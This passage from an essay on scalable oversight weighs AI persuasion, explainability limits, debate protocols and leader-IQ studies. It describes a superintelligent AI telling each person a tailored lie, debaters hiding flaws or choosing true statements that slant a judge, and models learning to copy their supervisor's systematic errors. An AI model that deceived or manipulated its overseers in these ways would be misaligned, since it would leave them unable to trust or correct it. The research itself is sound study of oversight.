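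The author answered that a human adviser seldom influences many other decision-makers at the same time, and that the politician still does nearly all the thinking about whether the advice is right and what the adviser stands to gain. The AI would be both adviser and executive assistant, and would summarize the documents and conversations through which the politician might have discovered a mistake. The author had no particular catastrophe in mind, but thought that many decisions could together be catastrophic even if no single one was.

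This partly satisfied the reader, who agreed that people would probably be strongly tempted to defer to AI that capable on every question of strategy. But the reader thought it odd to call this persuasion, because it hardly depends on how persuasive the AI is. That seems right, and it means that a company could test its model by having it argue with strangers for ten minutes and find it unimpressive, even though the same model could have enormous influence over someone who had worked with it for two years. Making the model less eloquent wouldn't reduce that influence much.

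### Whether anyone could be far more persuasive than the best people

Alexander also argues that AI would not have to be unimaginably persuasive to matter, since the best human persuaders are already very good. He mentions Bill Clinton's charm, Otto von Bismarck's statecraft and Steve Jobs's ability to inspire people, and expects a superintelligence to at least combine such skills.

Combining the styles of many persuaders could make a large difference, because different people fall for different persuaders. Suppose each of twenty persuaders can win over 10% of the public, and falling for one makes a person no more or less likely to fall for another. A system that could imitate all twenty, and choose the right one for each person, could persuade about 88% of the public without being better than the best human at any single style. The real figure would be lower, since some people are gullible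 and others distrust everyone. But even 40% would be four times what any of the twenty could achieve alone.

Alexander doesn't expect charisma to reach its limit at the level of the best humans. If the laws of physics prevented anything from moving faster than 15 miles an hour, many good runners would be tied at that speed. Instead, Usain Bolt is faster than everyone else, at the far end of a bell curve of billions of people. Alexander thinks Clinton is the same kind of outlier, and that it would be a crazy coincidence if nobody could ever be more charismatic.

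This is a good argument against a ceiling just above Clinton, but a weaker one against diminishing returns, because the next step up in charisma might change very few minds. Charisma also has no direct measure, so we judge it mostly by results such as elections, which depend on the economy and the opponent too.

Skeptics go further and question whether extraordinary persuasion exists even among humans. Most famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, and they may have been the right person at the right time. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to. Salespeople succeed largely by finding the right customers and making many attempts. A few chess players can get far ahead of everyone else because the rules are clear and results come quickly. But persuasion is noisier and may leave less room for skill.

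Some of these points are less reassuring than they look. If selling mostly means finding the right people and trying often, AI is very well suited to it, since it can talk to millions of people and keep trying after any number of rejections. And some politicians do seem to have had unusual talent. Admirers of Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson cite Johnson as an example.

Another skeptical argument is that AI should overtake people in mathematics long before it overtakes them in persuasion, because natural selection has long been improving human persuasion but has done little for algebra. People who could win others over probably had more children, and selection also gave people some resistance to persuasion. But our ancestors persuaded people they knew, a few at a time. Evolution could not have produced someone who has read most of what humanity has written and can hold a million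 private conversations at once.

Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. AI persuasion is therefore already superhuman in the modest sense of beating experts, but it is still far from superhuman in Bostrom's sense, in which one system outdoes everyone else put together. Most of the disagreement is now about how far beyond the experts AI could get.

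Evidence can settle some of the dispute between this view and Simonton's. If Simonton is right, groups should turn away from leaders who are far more capable than they are. Whether groups do so depends on whether those leaders can make themselves understood by simplifying. If influence instead grows with the gap, more capable AI models should change more minds in experiments than less capable ones.

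## Opposed views on whether a weaker party can oversee a stronger one

A company board that followed a strategy it couldn't understand, as in Barak and Edelman's example, wouldn't be able to tell whether the strategy was good until it saw the results. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people will be in this position with any AI system far more capable than they are. He thinks some of its decisions will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and understandable to people.

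Yampolskiy gives the example of a lender whose AI system uses a hundred facts about each applicant. An applicant would learn nothing from a report of all hundred facts and every weight in the system's neural network. A report of only the two facts that mattered most would be understandable, but it would leave out 98 others that might have changed the result. He thinks the same trade-off applies to every complicated decision.

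### Explanation as compression

Yampolskiy argues that the trade-off is unavoidable by comparing explaining a decision to compressing a file. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model and data behind the decision, without losing anything relevant. But no lossless method can shorten every string of bits. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits and only $2^N - 1$ shorter ones, so at least one string can't be matched with a shorter one of its own.

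The counting is correct. Most strings are nearly incompressible, and fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. But someone could have produced these strings by flipping coins. An AI system is useful because it has found patterns, and the argument doesn't show that any real decision resembles coin flips.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a result that avoids this weakness. They call an explanation completely faithful if someone could use it to calculate the probability of each of the AI's outputs as precisely as they liked. Let $Q(y|x)$ be the probability that the AI gives the right output $y$ for an input $x$, let $\ell$ be the length of the explanation in bits, and let $C(y|x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$. Apart from some small terms,

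$$-\log_2 Q(y|x) + \ell \geq C(y|x).$$

The first term is small if the AI is good at its job. So if no short program produces the right outputs, a good AI can't have a short, completely faithful explanation. A copy of the model would be faithful, but even a small model with seven billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits after heavy compression. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night would get through about four billion bits a year.

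The inequality matters less for oversight than it might seem. $C(y|x)$ can't be much larger than the output itself, because a program can always print the answer. If the answer is "yes" or "no", the inequality rules out almost nothing. A completely faithful explanation of a loan decision could be "the system approves this applicant with probability 0.03", which is short and exact but useless to an inspector who wants to know whether the refusal was fair. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts that matter for the purpose at hand.

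Rao (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Any explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs, but an explanation that covers only a limited range of cases can be far simpler and still be accurate for those cases. Suppose the lender's system refuses everyone who is currently bankrupt, whatever the other 99 facts are. "You are bankrupt" then accurately explains one applicant's refusal, but it doesn't explain the next applicant's.

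### How much explanation an overseer needs

In another of Yampolskiy's examples, a chess system justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. The other player learns nothing about how the system found the move, but can see that it was right. Yampolskiy uses "explanation" both for an account of how a system reached a decision and for a proof that the decision is correct. An overseer can judge a single decision with only the proof, and often with something weaker.

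Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, illustrate "verifiability without transparency" with a hypothetical conference organizer whose AI system claims to have produced a schedule without conflicts. The organizer can pick requirements at random, such as a speaker's free hours, and compare them with the schedule. If the schedule breaks ten of its hundred requirements, 29 random checks will find a problem about 95% of the time. If it breaks only one, checking all hundred is better than checking at random.

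Zhang and colleagues also allow for mistakes by the person checking. Suppose the organizer wrongly sees a conflict in 2% of checks and rejects the schedule if any check fails. A conflict-free schedule then passes 29 checks only 56% of the time. More checking catches more bad work but also rejects more good work, so a tired or inexpert overseer can't make up for unreliability by checking more.

An explanation of how the system works would still be valuable. Engineers need one to find out why a system failed, and a correct answer today is weak evidence of what the system will do next year. Yampolskiy's argument gives stronger reason to doubt that people can understand a system completely than to doubt that they can catch its bad decisions.

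### Proofs that nobody can read

If an explanation is treated as a proof, it has the limits of a proof, and some proofs are too long for anyone to read through. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) presents a computer proof that however the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on are split into two groups, at least one group contains three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes.

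Nobody will ever read the proof, but people have good reason to believe it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a checking program that had itself been proved correct confirmed a reconstructed version, using no more than 67 megabytes of memory. Checking took 2,608 days of processor time, about five times as long as reconstructing the proof. But people no longer had to trust a complicated search program, only a small checker that they could examine closely.

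They also had to rely on the formula the computer worked on. The checker can confirm that the formula has no solution, but a person has to decide whether it expresses the original question, because a correct proof about the wrong formula would not answer that question. This is easy to decide for a question about sums of squares, but it would be much harder for "this plan is good for the people it affects".

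### IQ and Gödel's theorem

Yampolskiy also argues that people may not be clever enough. He cites Hollingworth for the idea of a limited "communication range", though she never used that term. Since nobody has scored above 250 on an IQ test, he predicts that people couldn't grasp any concept that requires a higher IQ. But IQ only ranks people, so it's unclear what it would mean for a concept to require a rank that nobody holds.

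Yampolskiy also compares people's short-term memory, which holds about seven items, with a machine's, which might hold a trillion. People often get around this limit with pencil and paper, and the checker for the 200-terabyte proof got around a much larger one. He accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it, but thinks both could take more than any human has. Nothing rules this out, and it is perhaps his most plausible claim, but he supports it mainly with analogies, such as adults telling small children that storks bring babies.

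Yampolskiy's last step uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. According to the theorem, any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable. He compares decisions to statements about numbers and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation, just as some true statements have no proof.

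This argument doesn't work. Anyone can give each decision a number, but if a refused loan is number 17, we can't learn anything about the loan from facts about 17. The match would have to preserve what the decisions mean, and Yampolskiy says he isn't claiming that it does. The theorem also doesn't stop anyone from proving what a system decided. If a program prints "refuse" and stops, a step-by-step record of the run is a proof that it does so.

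Gödel's theorem might apply to a broader claim, such as that a system will never do a certain harmful thing however long it runs. But then a superintelligent system that used the same axioms couldn't prove the claim either, so the theorem can't show that a capability gap prevents oversight.

### Unable to explain, able to deceive

Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligent system couldn't truthfully explain some of its decisions to people but could easily tell them convincing lies. It could fit each lie to the listener's mental capacity and exploit their limitations. If he is right on both points, the capability gap makes the system harder to oversee without limiting its influence over people.

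The two claims are consistent because an accurate explanation has to match the facts, however complicated they are, while a liar can choose whatever story the listener will find easiest to believe. But a system that knows a listener well enough to invent the most convincing lie should also be able to find the best true simplification for that listener. Yampolskiy would reply that a simplification isn't fully accurate, but an overseer seldom needs full accuracy. For example, a doctor who says "nothing by mouth" leaves out much of the physiology without misleading anyone.

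The listener has difficulty telling an honest simplification from a lie when both are short, clear and suited to him. A second party who knew the subject as well as the speaker, and who gained by exposing the lie, would help. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed this a year earlier. Yampolskiy mentions their idea with some alarm and is surprised that anyone would want to make people the targets of competing explanations from AI systems.

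### Checking an answer and finding it

People who think oversight can work despite a large capability gap often start from problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Someone who wants to factor 8,051 by trying the primes in order needs 23 divisions to find that 83 works. Checking the answer, $83 \times 97$, takes one multiplication. The difference grows enormously with the size of the numbers. An ordinary computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but there is no known efficient way for it to recover them from the product.

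Checks like this can work even when the checker is much weaker than the system it checks. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, quotes four computer scientists who wrote in 1991 that "a single reliable PC" could monitor many supercomputers running powerful but unreliable software. A wrong answer fails the check no matter how clever the software that produced it.

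But the problem about sums of squares shows that this can depend on which answer is true. According to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), the split is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A list of which numbers go in which group is enough to prove that it is possible up to 7,824, and a patient person could check it. The proof of impossibility took almost 200 terabytes.

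Overseers tend to find it much easier to confirm a true claim that a system is unsafe than a true claim that it is safe. For example, a programmer can prove that a program contains a backdoor by pointing to it, but there may be no short proof that a program contains none.

It is hard to confirm or refute some claims, for example that a ten-year business strategy is good. Philosophical claims can't be settled even by waiting. If an AI system argues that a world with twice as many slightly less happy people would be better, no later event will show whether it was right. Zhang and colleagues restrict their theory to statements that are definitely true or false and that someone could in principle decide.

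### Rival systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue before a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each system tries only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, training the systems to win should also train them to be honest.

They support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Suppose the judge is limited to polynomial time, so the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the judge sees only a single proposed answer, it can settle the questions in a class called NP, whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. If two sides debate and both play optimally, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE,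 the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

Counting primes shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 78,500. She also has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers have to add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a half where she is wrong, and she has to divide that half in the same way. After at most twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can catch the lie by checking whether that number is prime, without having to count the primes below a million.

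The judge in a debate may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study debates in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to one mistake. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, 20 of which give the mistake's location.

The weak point is the assumption of optimal play. To know which half of Alice's count is wrong, Bob must be able to count the primes himself. If he had to guess, and only one half was wrong at each step, his chance of following the error all the way down would be about one in a million. Irving and colleagues place no limit on the debaters' computing power in their theorem, and they call the theorem an analogy, not a prediction about real systems.

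*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate can fail when the debaters' abilities are limited. Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it's the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range but can't say which, so he loses. A sensible judge would let Bob run the test here, but other disputes may have no such test.

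The proposed remedy is to have Bob estimate how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true. Alice then has to find a claim where his estimate is too high or too low. If she can't find the flaw in her own argument either, she gains almost nothing by hiding it. The drawback is that an honest debater can lose with a correct argument that depends entirely on one small piece.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a claim that most published papers support some conclusion. If Alice says that two thirds do when most don't, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on must fail to support the conclusion, so Bob has a good chance of catching her by checking a few at random. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single bad one would overturn her claim, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the proposed rules, Bob can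 win by showing that her argument is this fragile. The paper proves that no other rules can do much better without further assumptions about how human judgment works.

It is reasonable to distrust an argument that would fail if one uncertain judgment were wrong. Unfortunately, some of the most important claims depend on such arguments. For example, a proof is invalid if one lemma is false, and a program is unsafe if it contains one backdoor.

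Debate also needs a competent judge. Irving and colleagues imagine two systems arguing about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debate narrows to one inference, which the judge may be able to recognize as valid without knowing what the terms mean. They expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they worry that people will believe what they already want to believe. They also note that much human reasoning uses complex concepts that nobody knows how to reduce to mechanical steps.

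Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that in the worst cases each wrong verdict can cause many mistakes in what the system learns. In ordinary learning from labeled examples, the best methods make roughly one extra mistake for each wrong label. Lechner and colleagues also point out that a winning honest strategy can exist without training ever finding it.

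Long-term plans are also a problem for the halving method, because it works only if each step has one right answer, and plans depend on chance. Suppose Alice wants to show that a plan will succeed, and describes ten events in a row that each have a 50% chance of happening. Bob can't call any single event implausible, but the chance that all ten happen is about one in a thousand. He can point this out if the probabilities are known, but they seldom are for competitors' reactions or next year's politics.

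A debater can change a judge's mind about other matters even when the debate ends with the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often win with several different sets of true statements, so it can choose the set that also has this effect. In their mathematical model, a slant too small to affect the verdict can still convey more and more information over many rounds. For example, a judge could rule correctly on a hundred infrastructure bills while the debater's choice of true statements gives the judge a poor opinion of a loyal aide.

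### Drawing out what the model already knows

A more hopeful argument is that even a weak supervisor might be able to train a strong model without teaching it anything difficult. The model may already represent the right answer to a question, because it had to learn it to predict text or solve problems. The supervisor then only has to indicate which part of the model's knowledge he is asking for.

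Suppose someone with poor French wants a native speaker to sort French sentences into two piles, but can explain the task only by sorting twenty examples himself. He means to separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones, and gets four of the twenty wrong. The native speaker considers two rules, one based on grammar and one that has nothing to do with the piles. If she expects the examples to follow the right rule 80% of the time, and a wrong rule only half the time, the twenty examples favor grammar by

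$$\frac{0.8^{16} \times 0.2^{4}}{0.5^{20}} \approx 47$$

to one. She can then sort new sentences much better than he can. He couldn't have taught her French, but he didn't have to.

A third rule, though, fits all twenty examples: put each sentence where he would put it. If his mistakes are random slips, this rule is hard to learn, because nothing predicts which sentences he will get wrong. But if he always rejects sentences in the subjunctive, it is easy to learn, and a capable student who wants to please him will learn it. Irving and colleagues make the related point that a model trained directly on human answers can go beyond them only by removing unsystematic errors.

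This is a serious concern for AI systems, because people's mistakes are often systematic. People share prejudices and fall for the same tricks. A wider gap might make the problem worse, since a more capable model could predict its supervisor's mistakes more accurately. But it might also better understand what the supervisor meant. Reasoning alone doesn't settle which effect is larger.

The argument also requires that the model has the answer. A model that can't forecast the economy ten years ahead has no hidden forecast for a supervisor to draw out. In philosophy, a model may accurately represent what various philosophers would say about a question without representing which of them is right. The debate methods have a similar requirement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest debater can win holds only if the debater can correctly answer every smaller question that its argument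 breaks down into.

These arguments leave two questions for experiments. One is whether a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels learns what the supervisor meant instead of copying the supervisor's mistakes. The other is how often weak judges catch a stronger system's errors, with and without a rival system's help, and how quickly that rate falls as the capability gap widens.

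## Do groups turn away from leaders far above them?

The first direct test of Simonton's theory came more than thirty years after he published it. Antonakis and colleagues collected data over six years on 379 mid-level managers from seven multinational companies and two executive courses. The managers came from 30 countries, and by far the largest group was in Switzerland. Their average age was 38.

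The company's human resources office chose about twelve colleagues to rate each manager, so managers couldn't pick the people who liked them best. Most of these colleagues were subordinates, and the rest were peers and the manager's own boss. The 2,905 who replied, seven or eight for each manager, anonymously rated the manager on thirteen styles of leadership. Ten of the styles are typical of good leaders and include inspiring people, forming a strategy and helping subordinates reach their goals. The other three are typical of bad leaders and include stepping in only after something has gone wrong.

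Only 171 of the 379 managers also took the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a twelve-minute intelligence test, because the researchers could give it under supervision on only half of the occasions when they collected data. The other managers were similar in age, sex and personality, so the missing scores probably did little harm beyond shrinking the sample. The 171 IQ scores averaged about 111 and ranged from about 82 to 146.

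Antonakis and colleagues did not test the subordinates' IQ. They assumed an average of 106, based on the test publisher's figures for clerical workers, and added 18 points, the optimal gap in Simonton's theory, to predict that ratings would peak at a leader IQ of 124.

To look for a peak, they fitted a parabola to the ratings for each style:

$$\text{rating} = a + bx + cx^2 + \text{controls},$$

where $x$ is the manager's IQ. If $c$ is negative, the curve bends downward and peaks at $x = -b/2c$. The controls were age, sex, personality, company, country and year. They stop a company where everybody gives generous ratings, for example, from distorting the result.

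### A peak at 120

For eight of the ten good styles, $c$ was negative and statistically significant, seven at the usual 5% level and one only at the 10% level. The average peak was at an IQ of 120, and the small difference from the predicted 124 could be due to chance. Raters' satisfaction with their manager and their ratings of the manager's effectiveness both peaked at about 119.

People who like a manager tend to give high marks for everything, so these eight results are not independent. Scores on the good styles correlated with one another at around 0.6. In a second analysis, which used statistical methods to include the managers without IQ scores, $c$ was significant for only six of the ten styles.

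Antonakis and colleagues also expected managers with very high or very low IQs to score worst on the three bad styles, but found no significant effect of IQ on any of them. This counts against the idea that very intelligent managers seem remote, because their subordinates should then have been more likely to describe them as absent or uninvolved.

A straight line for IQ explained only about 0.5% of the differences between managers' ratings beyond what the controls explained, and the curve explained a further 3.4%. Testing only for a straight line would therefore have shown almost no link between IQ and ratings in this sample.

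At an IQ of 106, ratings were rising by 0.55 standard deviations for each standard deviation of IQ (about 12 points among these managers). They were falling by 0.37 at an IQ of 124 and by 0.61 at 128. (One sentence in the manuscript gives 0.37 for an IQ of 128, but the results table gives it for 124.) Even at 128, the fall was significant at the 5% level for only three of the eight styles.

These slopes don't quite fit the reported peak of 120. A parabola's slope changes at a constant rate, so slopes of +0.33 at the sample's average of 111 and −0.37 at 124 would put the peak at about 117. If 120 is right, the decline above it is probably gentler than the slopes suggest.

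The drop in ratings above the peak is also far from rejection. A parabola is symmetrical, so a curve that peaks at an IQ of 120 gives a manager with an IQ of 140 the same rating as one with an IQ of 100, which is average. We wouldn't describe a group as turning away from a manager because of average intelligence.

### Whether the curve really turns down

A parabola that bends downward must eventually fall, even if the ratings don't. The behavioral scientist Uri Simonsohn shows in *Two-lines* (2017) that this can badly mislead researchers. A logarithm keeps rising more and more slowly, but a test based on a parabola can indicate that it rises and then falls. A significant squared term shows that a relationship bends, but the relationship may be leveling off rather than falling.

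In *Bending Over Backwards* (2025), Simonsohn reexamines a study of creativity at work that fitted a parabola and concluded that employees who used AI a great deal were less creative than those who used it moderately. But 38% of the employees were near the bottom of the seven-point scale for AI use, and fewer than 10% were near the top. Creativity rose steeply among the light users and then leveled off, and the parabola could only match this by falling later. When Simonsohn removed only the lightest users, the decline among heavy users disappeared.

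The same thing could happen with managers. Suppose their ratings rise in a straight line up to some IQ and stay exactly the same above it. Let $t$ be the point where the rise stops, in standard deviations from the sample's average. If IQ follows a normal curve in the sample, the best-fitting parabola peaks at

$$\frac{\Phi(t)}{\varphi(t)}$$

standard deviations above the average, where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of managers below $t$ and $\varphi(t)$ is the height of the bell curve there. With this sample's average and spread, a rise that stops at an IQ of 101 produces a parabola that peaks at 120. The parabola then falls, although no manager in the example pays any penalty for being intelligent.

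To match the size of the effect in the real study, though, ratings among the least intelligent quarter of managers would have to rise by at least one and a half standard deviations for every 12 points of IQ. This seems too steep for intelligence alone to explain, so a pure plateau is possible but does not fit the result well.

Language might account for some of the steepness. The managers took the Wonderlic in English with a time limit, and most came from countries where English isn't the main language. An intelligent manager with poor English would get a low score, and might also get low ratings from colleagues in a multinational company because he has trouble expressing himself in meetings. That would make the low end of the curve steeper, and so help to produce a false decline at the high end.

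Simonsohn instead fits two separate straight lines, one for low values and one for high values. He counts a turn as real only if the first line rises, the second falls, and both slopes are statistically significant. His procedure chooses the dividing point to give the weaker line more data. In the creativity study, the parabola's squared term was significant, but the two-lines test showed no sign of a decline ($p = 0.81$). Simonsohn published the test six months after the managers study went to press. Antonakis and colleagues calculated slopes at high IQs, but Simonsohn points out that such calculations are valid only if the true curve is a parabola.

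A two-lines test on these managers might be inconclusive, because few of them were far above the peak. If their scores were normally distributed, just under forty of the 171 had an IQ above 120, and only about ten were at 128 or more. One manager scored about 146, 40 points above the assumed average of the subordinates. Removing that person made the curve slightly stronger, so the result doesn't depend on that one manager.

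Antonakis and colleagues also checked whether their model could predict the ratings of managers who weren't in the data used to fit it. Leaving out intelligence made its errors about 11% larger. That is decent evidence that intelligence matters to ratings, but a curve that rose and leveled off might have predicted the ratings equally well.

### What else could lower the ratings of clever managers

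Managers are a selected group, and selection can create patterns that don't exist in the wider population. If a company promotes some people for their intelligence and others for their social skill, its most intelligent managers will tend to have less social skill than the rest. But its least intelligent managers will have a lot of social skill, since that is why they were promoted, and they should get good ratings. In the study they got poor ones, so selection can't be the main explanation.

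Promotion out of middle management fits the results better. Suppose companies promote people for results, which depend on both intelligence and social skill, while colleagues' ratings depend mostly on social skill. Managers who are strong in both will soon move to senior jobs. Many of the very intelligent managers who remain will have weak social skills, so their colleagues will rate them poorly, even if a few more IQ points would make any one of them a better leader. The study compared different managers at one time, so it can't rule this out.

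A more basic problem is that Simonton's theory is about the gap between leaders and followers, but the study measured only the managers' IQs. If their subordinates' average IQ was 100 or 112, the predicted peak moves by six points. Antonakis and colleagues also suggest that the managers' work may have been partly about social and emotional needs, for which the theory puts the peak at around 115. Almost any peak between 115 and 130 could therefore have counted as support for the theory. And because the width of the comprehension range barely affects where the peak falls, the study provides almost no evidence about that width.

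There seems to have been no direct replication since 2017. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) comes closest to a contrary finding. It used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to compare ability in youth with later results in work, education, health and social life. It found no level beyond which more ability stopped helping or became a disadvantage. Allowing for a curved relationship explained, on average, an extra 0.1% of the differences between people, compared with 3.4% in the managers study.

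This makes a general penalty for high intelligence very unlikely. It is weaker evidence against Simonton's theory, which is about influence over a particular group, because a very intelligent person can have a good job and excellent health without leading anyone.

### Ratings and results

Colleagues' opinions of a leader can differ from the leader's results. In 2004, Judge, Colbert and Ilies combined many earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between leaders' intelligence test scores and how effective other people thought they were. If scores and ratings both follow a normal curve, the leader with the higher score in a pair gets the better rating about 55% of the time. According to *Being Smart Is Not Enough*, the correlation is stronger when researchers measure effectiveness objectively, for example by a team's performance.

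If followers undervalue intelligent leaders, that would produce this pattern, but noisy ratings could also produce it, because noise weakens any correlation. In the managers study, only about 16% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between managers, and most of the rest came from colleagues disagreeing about the same person.

Simonton found a correlation of 0.55 between American presidents' estimated intelligence and historians' ratings of their performance. On the same assumption as before, the more intelligent of two presidents would be rated higher about 69% of the time. But Simonton also found that the most intelligent presidents won their elections by the narrowest margins. Voters seem to have been least enthusiastic about some of the best presidents, which fits Gibb's cynical view of the public.

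The data cover only 41 presidents, too few for Antonakis and colleagues to test for a curve. The intelligence scores are also estimates made by people who already knew what each president had achieved, so some of the correlation may reflect historians' admiration rather than the presidents' ability. The narrow margins are harder to explain this way, because later admiration can't change the number of votes. But these presidents did win, so voters hardly turned away from them.

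Antonakis doesn't think very intelligent people should avoid leadership. He told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ is less of a problem in strategic roles, where people judge leaders mainly by whether they meet their targets. If so, a long record of good results could protect a leader from the penalty, which should be largest for someone new whose results nobody has seen.

### Swedish politicians and chief executives

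For decades, the Swedish military tested the cognitive ability of nearly every young man in the country at about age 18. A psychologist also interviewed those who scored average or above and rated their leadership potential. Both scores run from 1 to 9. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched these scores to the men's later careers in *Who Becomes a Politician?*

Average cognitive ability was higher among holders of higher political office. Men who ran for a municipal council and lost scored slightly above the rest of the population, and those who won scored further above it. Mayors were 0.68 standard deviations above average, and members of parliament were 0.84 above. Family advantage explains only a small part of this, because the gap between elected politicians and their siblings was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population.

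So parties and voters in Sweden don't avoid intelligent people, but they don't seem to look for the most intelligent ones either. In the figures behind Barak and Edelman's argument about leaders' test scores, doctors average 7.4 on the nine-point cognitive scale, economists 7.0, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2.

These figures are consistent with Simonton's theory. A member of parliament who is 0.84 standard deviations above average has an IQ of about 113, which is within the range Simonton recommends for leaders, 8 to 20 points above the group. But the figures are also consistent with intelligence always helping, if leaders also need other qualities. Medical schools choose students largely by their grades, so doctors are likely to score very high on a cognitive test, while a party also wants people who are likable, energetic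 and calm under pressure.

*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, uses the scores of 1.3 million men who took the same military tests, about 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, the top 8% on the psychologist's interview, and the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, the interview score and height. Adams and colleagues weighted each trait according to how well it predicted who became a chief executive: 58% for the interview, 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height.

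Suppose companies choose people by adding the first two traits with those weights, so that every extra point of intelligence helps a candidate by the same amount. Scores on the two traits have a correlation of about 0.34 among Swedish men, according to Dal Bó and colleagues. A man in the top 5% for the combination would then be about 1.1 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, or in roughly the top 13%. The real figure for Swedish chief executives was 17%, so a rule that never penalizes intelligence comes close to matching it.

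Adams and colleagues also found that chief executives with higher scores ran larger companies and earned more, with pay rising in close to a straight line. This is evidence against a decline, at least within the range the test can measure. But a score of 9 covers everybody more than 1.75 standard deviations above average, or above an IQ of about 126. The test can't distinguish a man just above that level from a man whose ability is one in a thousand, so the most able chief executives could be doing worse without the data showing it.

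Estimates for American companies are higher. Adams and colleagues cite one suggesting that 39% of the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies are in the top 1% for ability, judging by the universities they attended. Antonakis and colleagues treat similar findings as a sign that the best IQ for a chief executive may be well above 120, or that there may be no peak. But the university someone attended is a poor substitute for an ability test. Harvard, for example, admits people for reasons other than their test scores, and its graduates meet many people who can help them become chief executives.

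Evidence on chief executives also reveals less about followers than evidence on managers does, because a board appoints the chief executive, and employees who can't understand the new boss usually have to put up with it. The Swedish evidence shows what kind of people boards and parties choose, but not how willingly anyone follows them afterward.

### An experiment that would settle it

The clearest test would put the same leader in charge of two groups. Suppose a leader with an IQ of 135 leads one group with an average IQ of 100 and another with an average of 116, both with the usual spread. Simonton's full theory predicts a net influence of about 0.09 in the first group and 0.19 in the second, so the leader should have about twice as much influence over the more intelligent group. The superiority model, in which people accept whoever is better at solving problems, predicts more influence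 over the first group, because the leader is more intelligent than 99% of its members but only 88% of the second group's.

Having the same person lead two groups of different ability levels would remove most of the problems with the managers study. The leader's personality would be the same in both groups, so it wouldn't matter whether very intelligent people tend to have worse social skills, or whether companies have already promoted the best of them. The researchers would have to test the followers as well as the leader, and assign people to groups at random from a pool at each level. They would also need many leaders at least two standard deviations above their groups. Such people are rare in ordinary companies, but researchers could find plenty in a mathematics department.

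The groups should work on problems with right answers. The researchers should record both whether members adopt the leader's proposals and how they rate the leader afterward, because members might complain about a leader and still do what he suggests. It would also help to tell half the groups how well the leader had done on earlier problems. If a wide gap made members less willing to follow the leader only in the groups that hadn't been told, the gap would be preventing him from persuading them by argument but not stopping them from deferring to his record.

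Researchers could test a wider range of gaps with AI leaders, using models of very different ability and giving each the same name, manner and instructions. People might reject any AI leader simply for being a machine, so the experiment would have to compare AI leaders with one another as well as with a human. If stronger models had less influence than weaker ones when the style of their messages was held constant, that would be much better evidence for Simonton's view of very large gaps than data from ten managers with an IQ of 128.

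## Can the stronger party make itself understood?

In Simonton's theory, people far more capable than a group lose influence because the group can't understand them. The study of managers couldn't test this because nobody recorded how the managers explained things. Other researchers have studied the problem more directly by having experts teach beginners, pairing strong chess programs with weak ones, and training small AI models on the output of large ones.

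A patient who doesn't understand a doctor's "NPO" will understand "nothing by mouth". The doctor's default wording failed, but he could fix that by adapting to his listener. Someone who tries to teach algebra to a dog will fail however well he adapts. We could conclude that a very capable system can't explain itself to people only if it still failed after adapting to them.

### What experts forget about beginners

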